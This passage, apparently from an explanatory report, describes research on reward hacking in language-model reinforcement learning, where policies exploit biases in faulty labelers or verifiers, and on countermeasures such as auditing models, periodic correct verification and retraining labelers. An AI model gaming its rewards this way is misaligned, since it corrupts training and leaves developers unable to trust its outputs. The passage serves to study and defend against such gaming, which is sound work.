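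A separate model can also check a training run for signs of exploitation. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi gave labelers eight artificial biases, and the policies exploited six of them. They report that an auditing model that was not told about the biases flagged all six affected runs.

Developers can use detection to decide when to stop training or change the labeler, but occasional stronger verification can improve the training itself. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. When they did this every 10 steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Training that would otherwise have collapsed needed correct verdicts every second step.

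The policies usually kept the rewarded behavior but learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so it no longer influenced training, and the policies learned only from the correct verdicts. This might work for harmless habits such as repeating a phrase. A policy that earns rewards by inventing dates can't do so and remain accurate, so it would probably need much more frequent correction.

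The correct verifier in that experiment also made no mistakes, whereas a stronger factual labeler would still make some. The stronger labeler's verdicts will help most on the kinds of false claims that the weaker labeler accepts, so it is sensible to use it on a sample of recently accepted claims.

Developers can also retrain the labeler on responses known to fool it. In a study described by Gupta and Joshi, this reduced the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original labeler. A new search still found responses that the retrained labelers accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so a developer would have to keep searching as the policy changes.
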